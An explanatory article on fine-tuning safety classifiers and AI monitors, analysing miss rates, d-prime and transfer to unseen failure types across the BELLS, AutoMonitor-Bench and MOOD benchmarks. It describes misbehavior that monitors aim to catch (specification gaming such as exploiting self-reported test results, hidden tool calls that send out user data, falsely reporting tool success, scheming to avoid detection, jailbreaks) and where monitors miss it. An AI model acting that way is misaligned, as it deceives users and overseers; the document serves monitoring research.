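# Supervised fine-tuning as a baseline for safety classifiers: gains on known categories and losses on new ones

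## What fine-tuning a safety classifier means and what counts as a transfer loss

A safety classifier is a language model, or a small program attached to one, that reads text and returns a score for how likely the text is to be harmful. The text may be a user's prompt to a chatbot, the chatbot's response, or the transcript of an AI agent's work. An operator sets a threshold, and the system blocks any text that scores above it or sends that text to a human reviewer. Companies run these classifiers alongside their chatbots because a chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests still sometimes complies with them.

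Supervised fine-tuning is the most direct way to improve a classifier. Developers collect examples, label each one as harmful or harmless, and train the model, adjusting its weights until its answers agree with the labels. But nobody can collect examples of every harm. A classifier trained on weapons and fraud will also receive other kinds of requests, and training may have made it better or worse at classifying those. Finding out which requires comparing it with the same model before training, and much of the published evidence lacks that comparison.

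### Three kinds of classifier

The cheapest classifier is a general model with a suitable prompt. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, put a yes-or-no question about the text to the model, ask for 1 or 0 as the answer, and compute the score from the probabilities of the two answers:

$$p = \frac{P(1)}{P(0) + P(1)}$$

This needs no labeled data, and an operator who wants a different policy edits the prompt.

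A probe is a small classifier trained on a general language model's internal activations, the vector $h$ of numbers that the model computes at some layer as it processes the text. The usual form is logistic regression, $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Training fits only $w$ and $b$, a few thousand numbers, and leaves the language model unchanged. A probe adds almost no computation when the model has to process the text anyway, but it can only detect harms that $h$ already encodes in a form this simple a classifier can use.

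Fine-tuning changes the weights of the language model itself. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, was the first fine-tuned guard model to take a written list of categories. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) started from Llama2-7b, a general model with seven billion parameters, and trained it on three quarters of 13,997 prompts and responses that an in-house team had labeled. Moderation tools at the time enforced a fixed policy, whereas Llama Guard receives the policy in its input. The prompt lists numbered categories with descriptions, and the model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and then names any violated categories. The probability of the first token serves as the score.

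The original list had six categories, from violence and hate to suicide and self-harm. To make the model depend on the list, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated categories from the list in some training examples and relabeled those examples "safe". A user can therefore add a category that was not in the training data, and Inan and colleagues report some success with this. The training data covered the six categories unevenly, with 3,915 prompts on criminal planning and 89 on suicide and self-harm.

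### The training loss

Let $y$ be 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one, and let $p$ be the model's score. The cross-entropy loss for that example is

$$L = -\big(y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\big)$$

A harmful example with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.1 adds about 2.30. If $z$ is the number that $\sigma$ converts into $p$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $z$ is $p - y$, so confident mistakes produce the strongest corrections and examples the model already gets right produce almost none. In a language model, the loss applies to the next token, and Martin and Roger mask out every token except the one that carries the answer. Next-token cross-entropy then matches the formula above once the model gives nearly all its probability to the two permitted answers.

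Plain fine-tuning minimizes only the average of this loss over the training examples. It has no term that keeps the model's answers on other kinds of harm from changing. Those answers change because they depend on the same weights, and the formula doesn't determine the direction of the change.

Low-rank adaptation (*LoRA*, 2021) freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two much thinner matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. This reduces the number of trainable parameters by a large factor. *BaLoRA* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which $B$ starts at zero, so the model at the first training step is identical to the pretrained model.

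### Error rates and AUROC on ten items

Suppose a classifier has scored five harmful and five harmless items as follows.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Harmful? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags items 1 to 5. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier does not flag. It misses only item 8 of the five harmful items, so the miss rate is 20%. The false alarm rate, also called the false positive rate, is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. It flags only item 3 of the five harmless items, so this rate is also 20%. Recall is one minus the miss rate, or 80%.

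Moving the threshold far enough can make either recall or the false positive rate look good, so a fair comparison holds one of them constant. To measure recall at a fixed false positive rate, the tester lowers the threshold until the permitted share of harmless items is flagged, then measures the share of harmful items that score above it. In the example, recall is 80% if one of the five harmless items may be flagged, but drops to 40% if none may be, because the threshold then has to stay above item 3's score. Most real traffic is harmless, so operators care about false positive rates of 1% or less, and testing at that level requires at least hundreds of harmless items.

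AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table contains 25 pairs of a harmful and a harmless item. Items 1 and 2 each outscore all five harmless items, items 4 and 5 each outscore four, and item 8 outscores two. The harmful item therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80.

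Whether a transfer loss appears at all can depend on which of these measures is used. Suppose fine-tuning halves every score on some new kind of text. The highest score is now 0.475, so the classifier misses everything at the old threshold, but the order of the items is the same and AUROC remains 0.80. The loss therefore affects only operators who set the threshold beforehand on familiar data and cannot reset it on the new data. AUROC can also hide differences because it weights all false positive rates equally, including those no operator would accept. For very strong classifiers, Martin and Roger therefore use a variant that puts the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale and covers only rates between 0.1% and 10%.

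### Gain, transfer change and gap

Take any measure $M$ for which higher is better. Let $f_0$ be the prompted baseline, a model with no classifier training that simply receives the classification instruction, and let $f_1$ be the same model after fine-tuning. In-distribution data come from the same sources and harm categories as the training data. A novel category is one that the fine-tuning data lack, although the model may well have read about it in pretraining. Three differences follow:

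$$\text{in-distribution gain} = M(f_1, \text{in}) - M(f_0, \text{in})$$

$$\text{transfer change} = M(f_1, \text{novel}) - M(f_0, \text{novel})$$

$$\text{generalization gap} = M(f_1, \text{in}) - M(f_1, \text{novel})$$

A transfer loss is a negative transfer change. The generalization gap does not include $f_0$, so it cannot establish a loss. Some invented recall figures, in percent, illustrate the difference.

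| | In-distribution | Novel | Gain | Transfer change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted baseline | 60 | 40 | | | 20 |
| Fine-tuned model A | 95 | 50 | +35 | +10 | 45 |
| Fine-tuned model B | 70 | 35 | +10 | −5 | 35 |

Model A has the largest gap and is the best of the three on novel data. Model B has a smaller gap than A and is worse than no training at all. The definitions explain why, because substituting the first two into the third gives

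$$\text{gap after training} = \text{gap of the baseline} + \text{gain} - \text{transfer change}$$

A successful training run therefore widens the gap between scores on known and new categories unless the benefit carries over in full. That gap also includes any gap the baseline already had, which may only mean that the new test set is harder. In practice, these numbers are also noisy, partly because they vary with the training seed, which fixes a run's random choices. Dataset quirks unrelated to harm can also inflate an in-distribution score.

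*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) shows how much a gap leaves unexplained. Young tested ten released guard models on about 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 prompts written for the study, and reports separate accuracies for nine of the models. The last column below is a rough calculation, explained after the table.

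| Guard model | Public prompts (%) | New prompts (%) | Gap (points) | Gap from class mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 | 5 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 9.9 | 2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 | 25 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 21 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 4 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 16 |
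| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 40.6 | 15 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 5 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 3 |

These accuracies cover harmful and harmless prompts together, and the two sets differ in their mix. Roughly 40% of the public prompts are harmless (the paper's own counts do not quite add up), against 7% of the new ones. A model that lets most prompts through therefore scores higher on the first set than on the second, even if its miss rate and false alarm rate stay the same. LlamaGuard-3-8B, for example, was right on 97.3% of harmless prompts and 21.8% of harmful ones over the whole test. At those rates, the change of mix produces a gap of about 25 points, nearly all of the 26.2 that Young measured. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the same calculation gives about 3 points out of 57.2, so its fall is real, even allowing for the margin of 8.2 points that Young gives for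 the small new set.

Even a real drop in accuracy on new prompts does not show that fine-tuning did harm, because Young did not test the general models from which the guard models were made. Qwen3Guard scored about 34% on the new prompts. If its general model would score 20%, fine-tuning raised the score by about 14 points, but if it would score 60%, fine-tuning lowered it by about 26. Young suspects that some guard models had public test prompts in their training data, but he says the gaps between public and new prompts do not prove it. The size of the gap is also a poor guide for choosing a model. ShieldGemma-9B has a smaller gap than Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B but is 17 points less accurate on the new prompts.

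### Why the choice of baseline matters

Everything above depends on $f_0$, and a weak prompted baseline makes any training look good. The case for taking prompted models seriously comes largely from BELLS, a benchmark by the French safety centre CeSIA. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, gave six general models a short instruction to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one. The models were GPT-4, Grok 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large, and the tests ran in January and February 2025, so the ranking belongs to that period. Against them stood five specialized products: NeMo, Lakera Guard, LLM Guard, LangKit and Prompt Guard. The data comprised 990 direct prompts, a third of them harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak variants, in which a disguise or a framing story surrounds the request. The BELLS score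 combines the detection rates on the two kinds of harmful prompt with the false positive rate:

$$\text{BELLS} = \tfrac14\,\text{DR}_{\text{jailbreak}} + \tfrac14\,\text{DR}_{\text{direct}} + \tfrac12\,(1 - \text{FPR})$$

A detector that never flags anything scores 0.5. All six general models, from GPT-4 at 0.926 to Mistral Large at 0.825, scored higher than all five products. The best product, NeMo, scored 0.820 and was itself GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt. Prompt Guard scored lowest, at 0.646. GPT-4 had helped to label the data, which may have raised its own score but is unlikely to have raised those of the other five general models.

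Some of the comparisons were uneven because LLM Guard and Prompt Guard look for jailbreaks. On plainly worded harmful questions, LLM Guard detected nothing in nine of eleven categories. Mariaccia and colleagues defend the test because a real filter has to handle both jailbreaks and direct questions. Llama Guard 4, a later member of Meta's family, is a closer match, though they ran it only on the direct prompts. It trailed all six general models in ten categories and beat all six in expert advice, where it scored 46.7% and none of them exceeded 30.0%. One plausible reading is that simply asking a model whether a prompt is harmful is enough where everyone agrees on what is harmful, and that a trained classifier with a written policy is more useful where the policy is a matter of choice.

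BELLS compares different models with one another, so it doesn't measure a transfer change either. It does help separate two baselines that are easy to confuse. The definitions above use the same model before fine-tuning, which isolates the effect of training. The other baseline is the best general model available, which an operator could deploy instead. A fine-tuned classifier can improve on its own starting point and still perform worse than that model.

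By 2026 the general models no longer had a clear lead on harmful requests without a jailbreak. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems. On these requests, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B detected 94.9% and the general model gpt-oss-120b detected 93.5%, which is not a significant difference. The same guard model scored 33.8% on Young's new prompts. Well over half of the harmful prompts in BELLS-O were also new, handwritten or generated for the benchmark, but they were unambiguous, so novelty alone does not seem to make the guard model fail. General models kept an advantage on jailbreaks, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. The median specialized detector flagged 50.4% of harmless requests in a jailbreak wrapper, and the median general model flagged 14.2%.

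The same experiments show how much a prompted baseline's accuracy can change without any training. Waibl and colleagues tried three prompts on four general models: a one-line question and two longer policy-style prompts, one of which listed the harm categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 74.5% with the short question to 84.5% with either long prompt, while GPT-5.2's fell from 93.9% to 86.1% with the long prompt that had no category list. These shifts are larger than many of the transfer effects researchers try to measure. A fine-tuned model that appears to gain five points on a new category may score five points below the untuned model with a better prompt, so the baseline's prompt needs some tuning too, on data outside the test set.

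## Training on one kind of misbehavior (AutoMonitor-Bench)

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) is a benchmark that measures whether a language model can tell when another AI system has misbehaved. Yang and colleagues tested how well a small model detected programs that game their evaluation, before and after fine-tuning it on 153,581 examples of other misbehavior. Because they tested the same model both times, their results directly show how fine-tuning changed its performance on a kind of misbehavior it wasn't trained on. The share of gaming programs it missed rose from 49% to 70%, which Yang and colleagues read as a failure to generalize. But false alarms on the same kind of program fell from 35% to 7%. Together, the two changes suggest that the model had become more reluctant to flag anything, and that its ability to separate gaming from honest work had, if anything,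 improved.

### How the benchmark pairs good and bad behavior

The benchmark contains 3,010 samples in 1,505 pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same request, only one of which contains misbehavior, so a classifier can't tell them apart by recognizing suspicious topics. Yang and colleagues divide the pairs into three categories, ordered from the most open misbehavior to the most hidden.

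Safety and Permission Violations (1,172 samples) are open breaches. 976 are programs from synthetic datasets that pair a secure and an insecure solution to each task. The other 196 are replies to harmful requests from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people marked the better of two chatbot replies. Yang and colleagues used those preferences to decide which reply was benign. A preference only ranks two replies, so some of the "benign" ones may be harmful.

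The requests in Sycophancy and Bias (962 samples) are moral questions and problems in mathematics and science with known answers, each with a misleading hint such as a user's claim to be certain of a wrong option. A response counts as misbehavior if it adopts the wrong option and as benign if it doesn't. For the version published in July 2026, Yang and colleagues kept a misbehaving response only if the same model had answered correctly without the hint.

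Specification Gaming (876 samples) covers responses that exploit a loophole in how the work will be judged. Yang and colleagues rewrote items from seven existing sources, including programming tests and exams in professional judgment, and added hints about loopholes. One hint is that the system accepts the model's own report on whether the tests passed. Two annotators had to agree that a response was gaming.

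The classifier answers true or false, and the benchmark measures its miss rate and false alarm rate. Neither of the two main prompts explains that giving in to a hint counts as misbehavior. A model without fine-tuning has to guess this, so part of any gain on sycophancy may come from learning what the label means.

### The fine-tuning results

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with four billion parameters, using LoRA and a single pass through the data. They built the training corpus in the same way as the benchmark, with no responses in common, but did not require every misbehaving response to have a benign partner. The corpus has five parts:

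- insecure code, with 23,023 examples
- harmful answers, with 19,504
- sycophantic answers to questions, with 40,140
- sycophantic reasoning without a written-out thinking stage, with 14,710
- sycophantic reasoning with such a stage, with 56,204

They trained one model on each part and one on all five together. No training set contained specification gaming.

Each cell below gives the miss rate and then the false alarm rate, in percent. Bold marks tests that resemble the training data.

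| Training data | Insecure code | Harmful answers | Sycophantic answers | Sycophantic reasoning | Gaming in code | Gaming in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted baseline) | 59 / 29 | 17 / 51 | 54 / 5 | 62 / 6 | 49 / 35 | 33 / 11 |
| Insecure code | **0 / 3** | 27 / 39 | 57 / 2 | 69 / 0 | 86 / 6 | 47 / 0 |
| Harmful answers | 51 / 24 | **13 / 16** | 63 / 2 | 70 / 4 | 60 / 11 | 29 / 3 |
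| Sycophantic answers | 21 / 67 | 2 / 93 | **5 / 66** | 2 / 85 | 7 / 89 | 1 / 64 |
| Sycophantic reasoning, no thinking stage | 61 / 31 | 19 / 59 | 14 / 12 | **4 / 4** | 41 / 27 | 28 / 14 |
| Sycophantic reasoning, thinking stage | 40 / 47 | 15 / 82 | 14 / 52 | **11 / 61** | 29 / 79 | 8 / 69 |
| All five | **0 / 2** | **12 / 17** | **17 / 16** | **17 / 25** | 70 / 7 | 35 / 2 |

Training on insecure code produced the largest in-distribution gain. Misses fell from 59% to almost none, and false alarms fell from 29% to 3%. The near-perfect score may partly reflect regularities in the synthetic programs, since the training and test programs were generated the same way. On gaming in code, the same model missed 86% of cases, compared with 49% for the baseline.

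Training on sycophantic answers had the opposite effect. Misses fell in every column, to between 1% and 21%, but false alarms rose to between 64% and 93%. Even on the kind of data it was trained on, this model flagged two thirds of the benign responses, which is too many for an operator to use it.

The model trained on all five parts did well on everything it had seen. The increase in its misses on specification gaming came almost entirely from code. On gaming in answers, misses rose from 33% to 35%, while false alarms fell from 11% to 2%.

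### A shifted threshold or lost discrimination

A model may miss more harmful text after training because it has become worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless text, or because it distinguishes them as well as before but needs stronger evidence to flag something. Resetting the flagging threshold corrects only the second problem.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals, treats these as separate quantities. *A hierarchical signal detection model with unequal variance for binary responses* calls them sensitivity and response bias. The usual measure of sensitivity is d-prime:

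$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

Hit rate is another name for recall. The function $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so it converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. For example, $z(0.50) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. If the scores of harmful and harmless items form two bell curves of equal width, $d'$ is the distance between their centers in standard deviations, and moving the threshold does not change it. A $d'$ of 0 means the classifier does no better than chance.

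Before training, a hypothetical classifier misses 40% of harmful items and raises false alarms on 20% of harmless ones. After training, it misses 20% and raises false alarms on 42%.

$$\text{before: } z(0.60) - z(0.20) = 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09$$

$$\text{after: } z(0.80) - z(0.42) = 0.84 + 0.20 = 1.04$$

Fine-tuning halved the misses but did not make the classifier better at distinguishing misbehavior from acceptable behavior. Lowering the original classifier's threshold would have had nearly the same effect.

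The next table gives $d'$ for every cell of the experiment. A rate of exactly zero would make $d'$ infinite, so where the published rate rounds to zero, the table gives a lower bound calculated with a rate of 0.5%.

| Training data | Insecure code | Harmful answers | Sycophantic answers | Sycophantic reasoning | Gaming in code | Gaming in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted baseline) | 0.33 | 0.93 | 1.54 | 1.25 | 0.41 | 1.67 |
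| Insecure code | **>4.4** | 0.89 | 1.88 | >2.0 | 0.47 | >2.6 |
| Harmful answers | 0.68 | **2.12** | 1.72 | 1.23 | 0.97 | 2.43 |
| Sycophantic answers | 0.37 | 0.58 | **1.23** | 1.02 | 0.25 | 1.97 |
| Sycophantic reasoning, no thinking stage | 0.22 | 0.65 | 2.26 | **3.50** | 0.84 | 1.66 |
| Sycophantic reasoning, thinking stage | 0.33 | 0.12 | 1.03 | **0.95** | −0.25 | 0.91 |
| All five | **>4.6** | **2.13** | **1.95** | **1.63** | 0.95 | 2.44 |

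The result that Yang and colleagues stress looks different when measured by $d'$. On gaming in code, training on all five parts raised $d'$ from 0.41 to 0.95, which under the same bell-curve assumption corresponds to a rise in AUROC from about 0.61 to 0.75. Training raised the miss rate in five of the twelve specification gaming cells, but $d'$ was higher than the baseline's in all five. The increase was only 0.06 for the model trained on insecure code, which had an 86% miss rate.

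Miss rates also don't show the clearest loss. After training on sycophantic reasoning with a thinking stage, the model flagged 79% of the honest programs and only 71% of the gaming ones, so its $d'$ on gaming in code is negative, even though its miss rate there fell from 49% to 29%. On harmful answers, its $d'$ fell from 0.93 to 0.12.

### How far d-prime can be trusted here

The equal widths are an assumption. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* urges caution with $d'$ in detection tasks because responses often vary more when the target is present than when it is absent. Responses to specification gaming could easily vary more too, since it covers fourteen types of misbehavior. Simple arithmetic can test the main results without assuming bell curves.

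The apparent loss on gaming in code may come from comparing the models at different false alarm rates. The baseline passes 49% of the gaming programs and 65% of the honest ones. Reducing its false alarms from 35% to 7% would mean raising the threshold until another 28% of the honest programs passed. If a higher score always means a higher chance of gaming, the newly passed programs would contain at least as many gaming programs for each honest one as those that had already passed. Misses would therefore rise by at least $28 \times 49/65 = 21$ points, to at least 70%. The model trained on all five parts misses 70% at that false alarm rate, so the baseline could at best match it.

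The same reasoning does not settle whether training on insecure code reduced the model's ability to tell gaming programs from honest ones. The trained model misses 86% of gaming programs at a false alarm rate of 6%, and the baseline would miss at least 71% at that rate. The equal $d'$ values suggest no loss, but there was some if the scores of gaming programs are much more spread out than those of honest ones.

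Models that flag more than the baseline can be compared with the baseline plus random flagging. On gaming in code, randomly flagging 83% of what the baseline passes would raise false alarms to 89% and cut misses to 8%. Training on 40,140 sycophantic answers gave 89% and 7%, so its large drop in misses is only about one point better than random flagging. On harmful answers, the model trained on sycophantic reasoning with a thinking stage does worse than random flagging. It misses 15%, while the baseline would miss only 6% with enough random flagging to reach an 82% false alarm rate.

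Sampling error also makes the size of the rise in $d'$ after training on all five parts uncertain, though the direction is fairly certain. The benchmark has 298 samples of gaming in code, or 149 pairs. If the test used all of them, a rough 95% interval for the rise runs from about 0.1 to 1.0.

### A larger model, and what may move the threshold

The July version repeats the experiment on Qwen3-8B, which has twice as many parameters. Yang and colleagues describe the pattern as unchanged, and the miss rates fit that description. After training on all five parts, misses on gaming in code rose from 43% to 78%. However, false alarms fell from 47% to 0.7%, or one of 149 programs, so $d'$ rose from 0.25 to about 1.7. The 1.7 is fragile because it depends on that single false alarm. Across both kinds of specification gaming, misses exceed the baseline in seven cells, and $d'$ is higher in all seven.

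The larger model also shows a transfer loss on insecure code. Its baseline $d'$ was 1.31, and training on any one of the other four parts reduced it to between 0.78 and 1.05. The 4B model's baseline was only 0.33, which left little room for a decline. Transfer losses are therefore easier to detect when the prompted baseline is clearly above chance.

Plain fine-tuning could move the threshold because of the balance of labels in the training data. If the model can raise or lower all its scores together, training settles where the derivative of the loss, $p - y$, averages to zero, so the average score equals the share of training examples labeled as misbehavior. Training on mostly misbehavior therefore makes the model flag often, and this tendency may carry over to new categories. This is a guess, because the training data did not have to be paired and the paper gives no label shares for the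 five parts. Retraining on equal numbers of misbehaving and benign responses would test it.

Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. When Yang and colleagues added a few labeled examples to the prompt for GPT-4o-mini, its overall miss rate fell from 36% to 18%, but its false alarm rate rose from 32% to 48%. Its $d'$ rose only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.97, even though misses halved. The baseline's threshold therefore depends partly on how the prompt is worded, and comparing two models at their default thresholds is a poor way to tell which is better. Comparing recall at a fixed false positive rate would avoid the problem, but it requires scores, and the benchmark collects only true-or-false answers. An operator who has the scores can set such a threshold from harmless examples alone, before seeing any of the new misbehavior.

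### One run per training set

Both models are small. Yang and colleagues fixed the training seed at 2026 and report one result for each combination of model and training set, with no measure of variation between runs. They used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and do not describe trying others, so a lower rate might have kept more of the baseline's abilities. The amount of training also differed, since one pass at 64 examples per step takes about 230 steps on the smallest part and 2,400 on the whole corpus. A difference between two rows of the table could come from the kind of misbehavior, the number of steps or the balance of labels.

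The same training data can lower one model's miss rate and raise another's. Training on sycophantic reasoning without a thinking stage reduced the 4B model's misses on that category from 62% to 4%. With the same data and settings, the 8B model's misses rose from 53% to 64%, while its false alarms fell from 8% to under 1%. Discrimination improved in both models, with $d'$ rising from 1.25 to 3.50 in the 4B model and from about 1.3 to 2.2 in the 8B model, but the threshold for flagging fell in the 4B model and rose in the 8B model.

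## Guard models tested on failures kept out of training (the MOOD benchmark)

Yang and colleagues knew that specification gaming was new to their models because they had chosen the fine-tuning data themselves. An outside tester rarely knows whether a failure is new to a released guard model, because developers train these models on large safety datasets that may already contain it. For example, many of the 145 new prompts that Young used present a harmful request as academic research or corporate work. The wording was new, but the guard models may have been trained on the same kinds of harm. Even a new kind of failure is useful for testing for only a short time, because developers can add it to the next model's training data.

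In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by training their own guard models on data from which they removed certain failures. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), was published in May 2026.

### The restricted training set

The main training set has 85,164 conversations, each labeled safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues took user prompts from HH-RLHF, had one language model answer them with a specified degree of harmful intent, and had a second model score the harm in each answer. A second set of 533,620 examples, from the open Tulu-3 collection, is for training general instruction following. The benchmark's rules allow only a pretrained model and these two sets.

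Pretraining is outside their control, but Feng and colleagues argue that a model mostly learns which behavior is acceptable after pretraining, so leaving a failure out of the later data is a fair imitation of a real surprise. The seven failures they left out are

- jailbreaks, such as a harmful request written in a simple cipher (583 conversations)
- missing tools, where the assistant reports that a failed tool call succeeded or pretends to have a tool it lacks (1,458)
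- hidden tool calls, where the assistant secretly does something extra, such as emailing the user's data to someone (1,488)
- insecure code (1,998)
- scheming, where the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful goal and a plan to avoid detection (1,006)
- extreme sycophancy (2,203)
- controlling responses, which subtly push the user toward self-damaging behavior (1,499)

The last three use the same kind of prompt as the training data, so only the response is unusual. In the other four, the prompt is unusual too.

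To check whether the test failures had leaked into the training data, Feng and colleagues used a language model to judge which conversations matched a description of each failure. At least 92.8% of each test set matched its own description. In a sample of the guard model's training set, at most 2.9% of conversations matched each of six failures, but 7.8% matched controlling responses. If the sample was representative, that is about 6,600 training conversations. Feng and colleagues attribute most training matches to errors by the judge, but the errors they print are all test conversations that the judge wrongly rejected. Controlling responses may therefore be less new to the guard model than the other six failures.

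### Gain and transfer change for Gemma 2 9B

The guard model in the main experiment is Gemma 2 9B, an open nine-billion-parameter model from Google. Feng and colleagues added a classification output and fine-tuned it with LoRA. For the prompted baseline, they trained the same pretrained model only to follow instructions. They then gave it written principles and asked it to rate each conversation's compliance from 0 to 100.

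Both models were built from the same pretrained model, but the guard model did not go through the instruction training. The differences below therefore closely approximate the gain and transfer change defined earlier. Each model's threshold produces false alarms on 1% of the 2,160 safe test conversations, or about 21.

| Test set | Prompted recall (%) | Fine-tuned recall (%) | Difference (points) |
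|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution harm | 50.1 | 90.8 | +40.7 |
| Controlling | 13.8 | 82.7 | +68.9 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 20.2 | 49.9 | +29.7 |
| Scheming | 10.7 | 37.1 | +26.4 |
| Jailbreaks | 33.2 | 46.3 | +13.1 |
| Missing tools | 1.3 | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| Insecure code | 1.3 | 0.0 | −1.3 |
| Hidden tool calls | 14.7 | 2.8 | −11.9 |
| Mean of the seven held-out types | 13.6 | 31.3 | +17.7 |

Feng and colleagues report averages of 38.8% for the guard model and 18.2% for the prompted one. Both averages include the in-distribution set as an eighth column, although the project's *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* describes them as covering only the held-out types. Without that column, the averages are 31.3% and 13.6%.

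Fine-tuning helped on new failures, but less than half as much as it did in distribution. The average transfer change is +17.7 points, compared with an in-distribution gain of 40.7 points. The guard model's generalization gap is 59.5 points, but the prompted model already had a gap of 36.5 points without any classifier training, so most of the guard model's gap does not come from its training.

Controlling responses account for much of the average. Excluding them because of the audit lowers the transfer change to 9.2 points and the guard model's average recall to 22.8%.

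The fine-tuned guard model caught fewer failures than the prompted model on three types: missing tools, insecure code and hidden tool calls. Random scoring would catch about 1% at this threshold. Both models did about as well as that or worse on missing tools and insecure code, so the differences there mean little. On hidden tool calls, the guard model caught about 42 of the 1,488 conversations and the prompted model about 219, a gap much too large to be sampling error.

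Feng and colleagues suggest that the guard model overlooks deception about tools because it may have learned to treat any tool call as a sign of safety. In its training data, tool calls always succeed and the conversations are labeled safe. The researchers did not test this explanation. Alternatively, the prompted model may have seen similar examples in training, since the judge matched 3.6% of the instruction-following data to hidden tool calls, compared with 0.7% of the guard model's data. Judge errors could also account for that difference.

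### Why the prompted model caught so little

The prompted model caught only half of the familiar kind of harm. Feng and colleagues explain that it occasionally gives a safe conversation a very bad rating. Only 21 safe conversations may exceed the threshold, so a few dozen such ratings push it to an extreme, and most of the harmful conversations then fall below it too.

Results for the other models suggest that this effect can be severe. Feng and colleagues ran the same test on two more sizes of Gemma 2 and three sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open model family. With the compliance rating as the score, all five prompted models caught 0.0% of every failure, including the in-distribution ones. Ties are a more likely cause than an inability to recognize any harmful conversation, which is hard to believe of a model with 32 billion parameters. If 22 or more safe conversations receive the worst possible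 rating, flagging that rating would exceed the 1% limit, so the classifier has to let everything through.

A transfer change calculated from those five models would equal the guard model's recall, so it would attribute everything the guard model can do to fine-tuning. The Gemma 2 9B figures may have a milder form of the same problem. Fine-tuning a classification output provides both a finely graded score and knowledge about harm, and both raise recall at a 1% false positive rate. A prompted baseline that used the probabilities of two permitted answers, as Martin and Roger's does, would have far fewer ties. AUROC would also show whether the prompted model ranks conversations well despite its poor threshold. The project's software package, *MOOD Bench*, calculates AUROC, but the published comparison uses recall.

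*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that a model can rank well and still have a badly placed threshold. Jev is a model from TypeSafe AI that answers questions about a text with probabilities. Guo and colleagues asked it one generic question per benchmark, without giving it any examples, and its median AUROC over 31 benchmarks of alignment failures was 0.886. However, its average probability often differed from the true share of failures, so they recommend choosing the threshold on ten labeled items, which isn't possible for a failure that nobody has seen yet.

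### Whether more varied training data helps

A company's guard model trains on many more kinds of failure than MOOD's restricted training set contains, and enough variety might teach a model to recognize new kinds. To test this, Feng and colleagues added some of the held-out kinds to the training data and measured recall on the rest.

Some of the held-out types resemble each other. Training on missing tools helps with hidden tool calls because both involve deception about tools, so that gain is weak evidence about the effect of variety. Feng and colleagues therefore compare two arrangements. To test on scheming, for example, the "union" arrangement uses six guard models, each trained on the original data plus one of the other six types, and counts a scheming conversation as caught if any of the six flags it. The "all-but-one" arrangement uses one guard model trained on the original data plus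 all six types. Both arrangements benefit if one of the six types resembles scheming, but only the second can benefit from what a model learns by seeing the types together.

The table gives recall in percent for Gemma 2 9B.

| Held-out type | Original training set | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 37.1 | 58.4 | 81.6 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 23.5 | 40.7 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
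| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 68.6 | 61.2 |

Training on the types together clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool calls. No single added type raised recall on hidden tool calls above 20.8%, but all six together raised it to 40.7%. On the other five types, the combined model was about as good as the union or somewhat worse.

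The comparison is somewhat unfair to the combined model. Each of the six models in the union has its own 1% false positive rate, so together they may raise false alarms on up to 6% of safe conversations, while the combined model is limited to 1%. Its seven-point deficit on jailbreaks may therefore reflect the union's looser limit, and its lead on scheming understates its advantage there.

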